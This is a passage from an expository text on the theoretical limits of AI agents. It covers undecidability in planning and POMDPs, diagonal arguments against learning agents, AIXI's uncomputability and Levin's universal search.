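| Top | 1 | 0 | 010 | 11 | 010 |
| Bottom | 10 | 10 | 01 | 1 | 10 |

Laying tiles 1, 2, 1, 3, 3, 4 gives 10101001011 on both the top and the bottom, so this instance has a solution. In the level, each tile has a button that sends a copy of the tile's two strings into the corridor, one along the upper row and one along the lower. The upper row uses lava for 1 and ice for 0, and the lower row does the reverse. At the end, the player pushes the rows together. Lava and ice destroy each other, so the player wins if the strings match and nothing remains, and loses if a mismatch leaves anything behind.

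Others had already claimed that the game was undecidable, after building Conway's Game of Life inside it. Geller points out that they had not shown how their constructions could make a player win or lose. A level may contain a universal machine and still be easy to win, for instance if the goal is next to the starting position.

### Planning with complete information

Researchers in automated planning reached similar results earlier. A planning problem has an initial situation, a list of possible actions with their effects, and a goal, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. In 1987 David Chapman proved that one can encode any Turing machine and its input as a planning problem, so no algorithm can decide whether a plan exists. His encoding used an infinite initial situation. In the 1990s Kutluhan Erol, Dana Nau and V. S. Subrahmanian worked out more exactly which features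 of the planning language make the question undecidable. It is undecidable if the language can build names for an unlimited number of objects, such as "the block after the block after block 1", but decidable if there are finitely many objects and no way to name more.

In 1994, Tom Bylander studied the finite case, in which a fixed list of true-or-false features describes each situation. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks 2011), a survey first published in 1999, reports his finding that planning in this setting is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems an algorithm can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Thirty features allow more than a billion situations, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Planning can therefore be impractically slow, but it is still decidable.

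If the agent cannot see everything, undecidability can arise even in a world that has finitely many states and so cannot grow without limit.

### Planning under uncertainty

The standard model of an agent that acts on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has finite sets of states, actions and observations, and a table of probabilities *T*(*o*, *q*′ | *q*, *a*). Each entry is the probability that, if the agent takes action *a* in state *q*, the environment moves to state *q*′ and the agent receives observation *o*. The agent never sees the state directly.

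What the agent can have is a belief, which is a probability *b*(*q*) for each state *q*. After it takes action *a* and observes *o*, its new belief is

*b*′(*q*′) = (1/*N*) · Σ *b*(*q*) · *T*(*o*, *q*′ | *q*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all states *q*, and *N* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A well-known example is the Tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent wants to open the other one. It can listen as often as it likes before opening a door, but opening a door ends the game. Suppose that each time it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.8. If the two doors are equally likely at first and the agent hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Hearing it on the left again raises that belief to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, and a third time raises it to about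 0.98. The environment has only a few states, but the agent can have infinitely many beliefs.

A strategy chooses each action on the basis of the actions and observations so far. The reachability value of a POMDP is the least upper bound, over all strategies, on the probability of reaching a target state. In the Tiger problem the value is 1, because the agent can listen until it is as confident as it likes. But no strategy succeeds with probability 1, because the agent may have misheard however long it listens.

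This difference matters for decidability. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the difficulty of POMDPs depends on such details, and the table below mostly follows that review. In the table, a POMDP is posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together leave only one possible next state. A discounted reward counts for less the later it arrives.

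| What the agent observes | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | What is the highest probability of reaching the target? | Polynomial time |
| Part of the state | Can it earn a given total reward in a fixed number of steps? | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | Can it reach the target with probability exactly 1? | Decidable |
| Part of the state | What is the highest probability of reaching the target, to within 1/3? | No algorithm exists |
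| Part of the state, in a posterior-deterministic POMDP | What is the highest probability of reaching the target, to within any chosen error? | An algorithm exists |
| Part of the state | What is the highest probability of avoiding a bad state for ever, to within any chosen error? | An algorithm exists |
| Part of the state | What is the highest discounted reward, to within any chosen error? | An algorithm exists |
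| Part of the state | Can it earn more than a given discounted reward? | Undecidable |

"Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the number of states. This is consistent with Bylander's result, because a short list of features can describe an enormous number of states.

In *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*, Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2020) give an algorithm that approximates the best probability of avoiding a bad state in every finite POMDP. No algorithm can do the same for the best probability of reaching a target. So even if an agent cannot plan to reach its goal, the claim that it cannot plan to stay safe needs a separate proof.

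### Why settling for an estimate does not always help

When there is no deadline for reaching a target, no algorithm can always compute the best probability of success, or even a rough estimate of it, which would usually be good enough. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) extended their undecidability results to approximation in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, and Fijalkow and colleagues credit them with showing that no algorithm can always get within 1/3 of the right answer.

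Similar limits hold for numbers other than 1/3. According to Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, Anne Condon and Richard Lipton proved a more general result in 1989. For any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.01 and 0.99, no algorithm can distinguish the POMDPs whose value is at most the lower number from those whose value is at least the higher one. So no algorithm can guarantee an estimate of a POMDP's value with an error smaller than 1/2. An algorithm that ignores the POMDP and always answers 1/2 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

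Fijalkow gives a short proof for an agent that receives no observations, so its strategy is a list of actions fixed in advance. The proof is a chain of reductions that begins with Post's correspondence problem.

An environment can convert a string of binary digits into a probability of winning by tossing a fair coin before each digit. On heads, the game ends, and the agent wins if the digit is 1 and loses if it is 0. On tails, the game moves on to the next digit, and the agent loses if there are none left. The string 101 wins with probability 1/2 + 0 + 1/8 = 5/8, which is 0.101 in binary.

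**Comparing two strings.** Each action now stands for a tile. At the start, the environment tosses a hidden coin to choose between playing this game with the top string and playing it with the bottom string, with wins and losses swapped in the second case. If the strings have binary values *s* and *t*, the agent wins with probability *s*/2 + (1 − *t*)/2. This is exactly 1/2 when *s* = *t*, meaning the strings match except possibly for zeros at the end.

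**From "exactly" to "at least".** Suppose the environment plays two independent copies of this game with the same list of actions, and the agent succeeds only if it wins the first and loses the second. If *p* is the probability of winning one copy, the agent succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This equals 1/4 when *p* is 1/2 and is smaller for every other *p*. So some list of actions succeeds with probability at least 1/4 if and only if the tiles have a solution, and no algorithm can decide whether such a list exists.

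An estimate might still be possible at this point, because a puzzle without a solution could allow success probabilities just below 1/4. Fijalkow's last step rules this out by magnifying small differences. He first adjusts the game so that the undecidable question is whether any list of actions succeeds with probability greater than 1/2. He then places that game inside a larger one, which the agent plays in rounds.

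Each round begins with a hidden coin toss that puts the agent on a winning side or a losing side. The agent then runs its list of actions *n* times. On the winning side, the round counts as a win if all *n* runs succeed. On the losing side, it counts as a loss if all *n* runs fail. In every other case the round is void, and the agent plays another one.

If the list succeeds with probability 0.6 and *n* is 10, only about one round in 325 counts, but the agent wins about 98% of those, because ten successes in a row are far more likely than ten failures. With larger *n* and enough rounds, the probability of winning gets arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true for a success probability of 0.5001, although this takes much longer. But if no list does better than 1/2, winning rounds are never more likely than losing ones, and the agent wins the whole game with probability at most 1/2.

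The value of the larger game is therefore either 1 or at most 1/2, and an estimate within 1/5 of the value is enough to tell which. An algorithm that always produced such an estimate could be used to settle the undecidable question about the smaller game, so no such algorithm exists.

The result also rules out any planning algorithm that always returns a finite list of actions whose chance of success is within 1/5 of the best possible. Anyone can calculate how likely a given list is to succeed in a given POMDP, so such an algorithm would make it possible to compute the estimate that no algorithm can compute. Replacing "achieves the goal" with "does nearly as well as possible" is therefore not enough to avoid undecidability in an argument about agents.

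### When the agent keeps what it learns

In Fijalkow's construction, the environment keeps tossing coins whose results the agent never sees, so even if the agent knew the exact state at one moment, it would soon lose track. Posterior-deterministic POMDPs exclude this. In these POMDPs, the number of states the agent has to consider never increases, so once it knows the state, it can work out every later state from its actions and observations.

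The Tiger problem belongs to this class because the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens. So does any problem in which the agent can see its surroundings but does not know which of several fixed environments it is in, if each environment has a known prior probability. A simple example is two rooms that look the same but have the reward behind different buttons.

For this class, Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the reachability value to any desired precision. It explores the tree of beliefs the agent could form and maintains a lower and an upper bound on the value. The hard part of the proof is showing that the bounds always meet, because the agent may be able to stay in some part of the problem indefinitely. If it can, either it can become arbitrarily confident about which group of indistinguishable states it is in, or it can reach only finitely many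 beliefs while it stays there, so the algorithm can handle them as a finite problem.

Many problems fall outside the class, such as those in which a hidden quantity changes at random while the agent is not observing it. Some of these may still be solvable by an algorithm, because the general theorem shows only that no single algorithm handles every POMDP.

### Discounting

Fijalkow's magnifying game works because the agent can afford thousands of void rounds. If delay has a cost, this changes. Let the agent receive a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1 at each step *t*, and let its total score be

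*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where the discount factor *γ* is less than 1. After the first *n* steps, all later rewards together can add at most

*γⁿ* + *γⁿ*⁺¹ + … = *γⁿ*/(1 − *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.9, this is 10 · 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 0.01 at *n* = 66. So if an error of 0.01 is acceptable, looking 66 steps ahead is enough. An algorithm can find the strategy with the highest expected score over 66 steps, because there are only finitely many ways to choose an action after each possible history. The agent's expected total will be within 0.01 of the best possible, whatever it does afterwards.

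The calculation can still be far too long to do by listing every possible history. With two actions and two observations, there are 4⁶⁶ possible histories of 66 steps, or about 5 × 10³⁹. If *γ* were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the agent would have to look 917 steps ahead for the same error. Practical algorithms avoid listing every history, but Fijalkow and colleagues note that scale remains the difficulty in discounted problems.

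The survey by Boutilier and colleagues contradicts this, describing even a near-optimal strategy for discounted rewards over an unlimited time as undecidable to find. It relies on a result that Madani, Hanks and Condon announced in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999), and Hanks is an author of both. The 1999 abstract includes discounted rewards among the models covered and extends the results to the corresponding approximation problems. Madani and colleagues restrict the claim about approximation to undiscounted objectives in the abstract of their 2003 article. Boutilier and colleagues probably took the broader wording from the 1999 paper. The 66-step calculation shows that the narrower wording is correct.

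According to both versions, even with discounting, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP and every threshold whether some strategy scores above the threshold. The best possible score can still be approximated to any precision. If that score is 5.3 and the threshold is 5, a good enough estimate gives the answer. If the score is exactly 5, no estimate, however precise, can rule out a value slightly above or slightly below 5.

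Discounting makes approximation possible by making distant rewards add almost nothing to the score. With *γ* = 0.9, a single reward of 1 at step 100 adds less than 0.00003. An agent that could certainly reach its goal at step 100 would score almost the same as one that never reached it, so a good estimate of the discounted score may be very little help in judging whether the agent can eventually reach the goal.

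## Testing for a diagonal argument: an environment built to defeat a given agent

For certain kinds of agents, a diagonal argument can prove that no single agent does well in every environment. The proof takes an agent's program and builds an environment around it in which that agent always fails but another agent could succeed.

### The defeating environment

Suppose that an agent has two buttons, left and right. In each round it presses one and receives a reward of 0 or 1. Its program takes the history so far, meaning all the earlier presses and rewards, and returns the next press. The environment contains a copy of that program and uses it to set the reward:

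```
reward(history, press):
    if press == agent(history):
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use this environment in one of their proofs.

For example, an agent called the repeater presses left first. After that, it repeats its last press if that press earned a reward, and switches if it did not. The environment runs the repeater's program to find out which button comes next and rewards the other one, so the repeater never earns anything. A different agent, the alternator, is then placed in the same environment. It presses right first and then alternates, whatever happens.

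| Round | Repeater presses | Repeater's reward | Alternator presses | Press that the copy predicts for the alternator's history | Alternator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0 | right | left | 1 |
| 2 | right | 0 | left | right | 1 |
| 3 | left | 0 | right | left | 1 |
| 4 | right | 0 | left | right | 1 |
| 5 | left | 0 | right | left | 1 |

When the alternator plays, the copy of the repeater inside the environment uses the alternator's history. Every press has earned a reward, so the copy always predicts a repeat and the environment always rewards a switch. The alternator gets a perfect score, so the goal was achievable.

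The repeater's designer could make it abandon its rule after ten failures in a row, but then a new environment could be built to defeat the revised program, just as a new program can be written to defeat a patched halting tester.

This construction has the self-application and the reversal that the loose argument from the halting problem lacks. Swapping left and right changes every possible press, as Lawvere's theorem requires. The proof uses the method of the halting proof but not the halting theorem itself.

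The argument works only if the agent is computable. One can write the same definition for an uncomputable agent, but no program could then calculate the rewards. The environment would therefore not be computable, so it would not refute a claim that the agent does well in every computable environment.

The agent's program must also halt on every history, because the environment runs that program and would otherwise never return a reward. An agent can't avoid defeat by running the environment's program to see which button gives a reward. The environment runs the agent, which runs the environment, and so on, so the agent never presses a button.

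The agent must be deterministic too, because otherwise the copy might press a different button from the original.

Finally, the environment has to contain the agent's program, and the disputed claim has to cover such environments. A claim about every computable environment covers them even if nobody has built one, but a claim about a few environments chosen before the agent existed may not. The environment must also compute the agent's press in every round, which usually takes at least as much computing as the agent does, so the argument might not refute a claim limited to environments that compute much less than the agent.

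### Putnam and the cleverest possible learning machine

Hilary Putnam published an argument of this form in 1963, about prediction rather than action. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly observations support a prediction. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam treated such a definition as a design for a learning machine, and asked whether a cleverest possible learning machine could exist.

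Suppose the machine reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each next digit. Putnam required that if some program generates the sequence, then from some point on the machine always gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2. He also required the machine to be computable, in a slightly weaker sense than the one used here.

No machine can meet both requirements. Given any computable machine, let the next digit be 0 whenever the machine gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and let it be 1 otherwise. A program can generate this sequence by running the machine, but the machine never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2.

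Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After *k* ones in *n* digits, it gives the next digit a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being 1. Along the defeating sequence, the first five probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and 1/2, so the sequence begins 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and it continues to alternate forever. The rule cannot detect this simple pattern because it uses only the counts of the digits, not their order.

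Carnap replied that his published methods assumed no order among the observations. He also wanted to consider only "laws of finite span", where what happens at a position depends only on a fixed number of positions just before it. This excludes one of Putnam's examples, a law that the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap said that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish it, and that an adequate theory of those methods should be able to do so too.

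Carnap's restriction avoids the contradiction, at least for laws that involve no chance. Any sequence of digits that obeys such a law eventually settles into a repeating pattern. A program can list all such sequences and always predict from the first one on the list that matches the digits seen so far. It will make only finitely many mistakes on any of them. Some sequence still defeats the program, but that sequence never settles into a repeating pattern, so Carnap would not have required a machine to learn it.

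Putnam believed that scientists already use a method that meets both of his requirements: they accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far. If the true hypothesis is computable and somebody eventually proposes it, this method will settle on it. But the hypotheses come from outside the method, and in 1994 Kevin Kelly and two colleagues asked why Carnap's methods should not get the same outside help. Sterkenburg agrees that the comparison is unfair. If a program generates the hypotheses, the whole method is computable and has a defeating sequence. If the hypotheses may come from an uncomputable source, a method like Carnap's could use that source too.

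A program cannot supply all the hypotheses needed. It can list every program, but some of those eventually stop producing digits, and no algorithm can list only programs that never stop and still cover every computable sequence.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that takes a weighted average of the predictions of all computable predictors and shifts weight towards those that have done well. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) measures performance by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to the digit that came next. On any sequence, the total loss of the average exceeds the loss of a predictor with initial weight *w* by at most −log₂ *w*. For a weight of one in a million, this bound is about 20 bits over the entire infinite sequence. But no program can calculate this average, because such a program would meet both of Putnam's requirements, and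 he proved that no program can.

Leonid Levin gave a rigorous form to another of Solomonoff's proposals, which also includes programs that may stop producing digits. A program can approximate the resulting probability of any finite sequence from below, although it cannot tell how close it has come. Even if this is enough to count as a method for computing those probabilities, predicting the next digit requires dividing one by another, and Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate all of these ratios from below. Still weaker kinds of computability do not help, because a new diagonal argument applies each time. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam was right that there is no universal learning machine.

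### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Shane Legg asked how complicated the defeating sequences are in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He measured this by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen universal machine *U*. For a sequence *ω*,

*K*(*ω*) = the smallest |*q*| such that *U*(*q*) = *ω*,

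where |*q*| is the length of the program *q*. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Choosing a different universal machine changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, because each machine can run an interpreter for the other.

Legg's predictors are programs that output a single binary digit as their guess. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. For any predictor *p*, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of *p*'s guess. The shortest program for *p*, plus a short instruction to run it and reverse the answer, generates this sequence. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *c* is the length of the instruction.

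Suppose *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It never learns its own defeating sequence, so that sequence must have complexity greater than *n*. Therefore *K*(*p*) + *c* > *n*, which means *p* itself must have a complexity of at least about *n*. No short program can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity, even with unlimited time and data.

The theorem is about learning all such sequences, but a simple predictor can learn some very complex ones. For example, if a sequence is a million random digits followed by zeros forever, a program that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first million digits.

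Legg also shows that a predictor need not be much more complex than his theorem requires. Let *h* be the number of programs of at most *n* bits that produce digits forever. A predictor that stores *h* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. After seeing *k* digits, it runs all the programs of at most *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have produced *k* + 1 digits. It then copies the next digit from one whose output matches the digits seen so far. Once *k* is large enough, only the *h* endless programs get that far, so the predictor never waits for a program that has stopped producing digits. Storing *h* takes about *n* + 1 + 2 log₂(*n* + 1) bits, or about 114 bits when *n* is 100.

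Such a predictor exists for every *n*, but writing it requires knowing *h*, and no algorithm can calculate *h* for every *n*. Proving that a given predictor is this powerful is also difficult. If a formal system could prove it for arbitrarily large *n*, a short program could search through the proofs and output a suitable predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts Legg's theorem. Legg concludes that beyond a moderate level of complexity, the mathematical study of predictors is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

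### Agents that learn to act well

Lattimore and Hutter extended these questions from predictors to agents that choose actions and receive discounted rewards. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in a given class, the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible shrinks to zero over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

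The button environment shows that no computable, deterministic agent is even weakly optimal in all computable environments. In the version built to defeat a given agent, that agent's expected reward is always 0 and the best possible is always 1, so the gap never shrinks.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no deterministic agent is strongly optimal, even if it is uncomputable. Their proof does not involve running the agent's program. Suppose pressing left always gives a reward of 1/2, pressing right always gives nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that presses right three times in a row loses more than a quarter of the reward it could have expected from that point on. A strongly optimal agent must therefore eventually stop doing this.

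Now suppose the environment is changed so that, after the agent has stopped, the third press of right in a row pays 1, and so does every press of right after that. The agent never presses right three times in a row again, so it sees no difference. It goes on earning at most 1/2 per round, and more computing power would not change that. An agent that kept pressing right would have a discounted average of 0.81.

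Random exploration can avoid this problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent whose probability of exploring falls towards zero. If the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead, it is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability 1. A small chance of exploring lowers expected reward only slightly, whereas a deterministic agent takes the full loss whenever it explores.

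With ordinary discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent. It goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. It also occasionally explores at random, in longer and longer bursts. No program can carry out this strategy, because no program can list all the computable environments. But a program with a source of random numbers can do it if the environments come from a smaller class that a program can list, such as deterministic worlds with finitely many states and fractional rewards.

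The type of discounting matters too. If the reward at step *k* has weight 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), the agent has to look further ahead as time goes on. Lattimore and Hutter prove that in this case no deterministic agent, computable or not, is weakly optimal.

An agent can be asymptotically optimal in either sense without achieving its goals. If it falls into a trap it cannot escape, it counts as optimal from then on, because no action could improve its situation.

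### How much one defeat costs

Lattimore and Hutter do not think their result is a serious problem for building general AI. They point out that the defeating environment is about as complex as the agent itself, and that the world does not generally seem to be designed against us. They see a possible exception if the environment is itself a learning agent, since the two might then grow endlessly more complex in response to each other.

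The measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives a way to put a number on the cost of a defeat. It adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent, the sum runs over the environments *μ*, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

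If an agent succeeds in every environment of complexity up to 100, an environment that defeats it must have a complexity of more than 100. That environment's weight in the agent's score is less than 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so complete failure there would hardly affect the score.

This is true of each defeating environment separately. Environments above complexity 100 are so numerous that their combined weight can be far greater than 2^(−100). An agent could still lose a substantial part of its score across them, but the diagonal argument does not show that it does. Simple agents also have simple defeating environments. A very short program describes the repeater, so the environment that defeats it is also simple and has a much larger weight.

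Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their aim of relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. Equal weights can make all predictors equally good on average, which is one form of the No Free Lunch theorem, so they would not be a neutral alternative. The measure is also hard to turn into a test because, as Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), it is only asymptotically computable.

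The weights also depend on the universal machine used to define *K*, a problem Leike and Hutter examine in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). The effect can be large. For any universal machine and any environment that defeats a given agent, we can build a new machine that produces this environment if the first digit of its program is 0. If the first digit is 1, the new machine runs the rest of the program as the old machine would.

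On the new machine, which is also universal, the defeating environment has a program one bit long and a weight of 1/2. If its complexity was 101 bits before, its weight has grown by a factor of 2^100. That fixed difference of 100 bits matters a great deal here, though it may not in a theorem about arbitrarily long sequences. So the claim that one defeat barely lowers the agent's overall score needs a reason to prefer the original machine.

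### Tossing a private coin

An agent can avoid total defeat by making its choices unpredictable. Suppose it tosses a fair coin in each round and presses left on heads and right on tails. The environment can run the agent's program but cannot predict the toss. Whichever button the environment rewards, the agent presses it with probability 1/2, so it earns half the available reward on average.

The environment must have no access to the coin. Most software generates its "random" numbers with a deterministic program that starts from a number called a seed. An environment that contained both the program and the seed could reproduce every toss.

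An agent that always tossed a coin would also earn only half the reward in an environment where choosing left is always rewarded. It would do better to follow some other rule and use the coin only if that rule kept failing.

Acting randomly cannot guarantee an agent much more than half the reward in such environments. Legg points out that a program can estimate how likely a randomised predictor is to guess each digit, and then output the less likely one. An environment can use the same method against an agent. If the agent presses left with probability 0.7, the environment can reward right, so the agent succeeds only 30% of the time.

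Lattimore and Hutter did not know whether a program with a source of random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. Legg's method appears to rule it out, at least for programs that finish with probability 1 on every history. An environment that always rewards the button the agent is less likely to press limits the agent to about half the reward or less, while another agent could earn all of it.

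### Oracles that can answer at random

The button environment can predict the agent, but the agent cannot predict the environment. Reflective oracles let each reason about the other without contradiction. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult during a calculation. One can ask a reflective oracle whether a program *T* outputs a symbol α with a probability greater than *p*, even if *T* itself consults the oracle. If *T* always finishes, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is greater than *p* and no when it is smaller. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

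*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program, *T*, designed to contradict the oracle. *T* queries the oracle about whether *T* will output α with a probability greater than 1/2, then outputs β if the oracle answers yes and α if it answers no.

If the oracle always answered yes, *T* would never output α, and if it always answered no, *T* would always output α, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if it answers yes half the time, *T* outputs α with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The diagonal argument fails because the reversal now has a fixed point at 1/2.

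A reflective oracle cannot be used to solve the halting problem because, according to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), its random answers remove too much of the information needed. The same paper proves that one such oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that converge on the correct value, though there may be no way to tell how close they are. The answer to a halting question is also limit-computable, because a program can guess "runs for ever" while it simulates the program in question, and switch to "stops" if the simulation stops.

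Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to study games in which each player tries to predict the others. If all the players made their predictions by running one another's programs, none of them would ever finish. An oracle makes it possible to define a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best responses to a player's beliefs about which strategies in the class the others are using. Wyeth and colleagues show that some limit-computable strategies learn to play well against one another in any computable game, even if the players do not know the rules at first. Over time, the probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1. They present this as both a correction and an extension of the 2016 paper, which they say did not fully prove a solution to the original problem in game theory.

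Suppose that the agent and the button environment can both consult the reflective oracle. The environment asks which button the agent will press, and the agent asks which button will give the reward. This is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random. The agent still gets half the reward on average, but now no other strategy has a higher expected reward against that environment. Reflective oracles are not computable, so real software could only approximate one.

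### AIXI, an agent that no program can run

Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI extends Solomonoff's approach from prediction to action. It considers every computable environment, including those that involve chance, and gives more weight to simpler ones. As it receives observations, it shifts weight towards environments in which those observations were more likely. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward under these weights.

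The diagonal argument does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable and so no computable environment can contain a program for it and reward the opposite action. AIXI still fails in some computable environments for a different reason. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI eventually stops exploring, which disproved Hutter's conjecture that it was weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter believe that adding bursts of exploration would fix the problem.

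*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, studies how far AIXI is from being computable. It uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies yes-or-no questions by how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" must come before a test a program can carry out. A program halts on a given input if there is a step at which it stops, so the halting problem needs only "there is". Whether a program halts on every input is a harder question. It needs both phrases, since for every input there must be a step at which the program stops. No limit-computable procedure can answer this question for all programs.

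Leike and Hutter consider two definitions of AIXI's expected reward, which differ in how they treat environments that may stop responding. Under one, finding even a nearly best action is at least as hard as telling whether a program halts on every input. Under the other, a nearly best action is limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its choice and eventually settle on such an action. But finding one is still at least as hard as the halting problem, so no program can always output a nearly best action and then halt.

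## Separating the knowledge that a goal can be reached from reaching it

An algorithm can reach a goal without first finding out whether the goal is reachable. Suppose the goal is to write out a complete record of a given program's run on a given input, ending with the step at which it stops. This is possible exactly when the program halts, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether the goal is reachable. But an algorithm that runs the program and writes down each step will reach the goal whenever it is reachable.

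In the same way, a player who can restart a Super Mario level and tries every sequence of button presses will eventually win if the level can be won.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin announced a method that does the same for any problem whose solutions a program can check. Finding the prime factors of a large number is one example, because a program can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

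The search runs every possible program in parallel and tests their outputs. A program of length *L* bits gets 2^(−*L*) of the computing time, so a 3-bit program gets 1/8 of it and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. No program may be the beginning of another, so the shares never add up to more than 1. The search stops as soon as an output passes the test.

Suppose a 20-bit program finds a solution, and running it and checking its output takes 1,000 steps. The program gets about one step in every 2^20, or 1,048,576, so the search finishes within about a billion steps. In general, if a program of length *L* needs *t* steps, the search needs at most about 2^*L* · *t* steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) specifies that *t* has to include the time for checking the answer.

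The search is easier to program in phases. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a version in which phase *i* runs every program shorter than *i* bits for 2^(*i*−*L*) steps, where *L* is the program's length in bits. The 20-bit program first gets enough time in phase 30, when it runs for 2^10 = 1,024 steps. All the phases through phase 30 take at most about two billion steps together, so starting again in each phase only doubles the total number of steps.

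Nobody needs to know in advance that the 20-bit program exists. Every finite solution has a program that prints it, so the search succeeds whenever a solution exists.

The search can take a very long time. At a billion steps per second, the 20-bit example takes about a second. If the shortest useful program has 40 bits and also needs 1,000 steps, the search could take about 13 days, and with 60 bits about 37,000 years. The factor 2^*L* does not grow with the size of the problem, but *The New AI* notes that it may be large enough to make the method infeasible in practice. In the talk *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) stresses that his notion of optimal search ignores constant factors completely, and supposes that people have efficient ways of guessing built in.

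If no solution exists, the search runs forever without reporting that there is none. No improved search could always either find a solution or correctly report that none exists, because such a search could solve the halting problem by looking for a record of a given program running until it halts. For goals whose success can be recognized in finite time, the halting theorem therefore limits the ability to predict whether a goal can be reached, not the ability to reach it.

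Levin's search needs a test that recognises success. It cannot be used to decide whether a given program halts, because no test can confirm every correct answer of "runs for ever". It must also be able to fail a huge number of times without doing harm. This is possible in a calculation, a simulation or a game that can be restarted, but an agent in the physical world may enter a state it cannot recover from on its first attempt.

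*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts the search to interactive tasks that involve chance, where the same program can take a different number of steps each time it runs. A single success is then weak evidence of how reliable the program is, so the search has to repeat the test, and the usual assumption that checking is quick may be false.

### A game that no program can play perfectly

In 1957 Michael Rabin described a game that one player can always win, but for which no program can compute the winning moves. The rules use a computable function *g* on the whole numbers from 0 upwards:

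1. Player I picks a number *i*.
2. Player II sees *i* and picks a number *j*.
3. Player I sees both and picks a number *k*.

Player I wins if *g*(*k*) = *i* + *j*, and otherwise Player II wins. The game always ends after three moves, and anyone can find out who won by computing *g*(*k*).

Let *G* be the set of all values that *g* takes. Player I cannot win with any *k* if *i* + *j* is outside *G*. So if infinitely many numbers lie outside *G*, Player II has a winning strategy, because for any *i*, at least one of those numbers is at least as large as *i*.

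To stop any program from carrying out this strategy, Rabin needed *G* to be a simple set, which means that

- a program can list the members of *G*,
- infinitely many numbers are outside *G*, and
- no program can list an infinite set of numbers that are all outside *G*.

Emil Post had shown in 1944 how to construct such a set. His construction takes all the programs that list numbers, labels them 0, 1, 2 and so on, and runs them in parallel. The first time program *e* lists a number greater than 2*e*, the construction puts that number into *G*.

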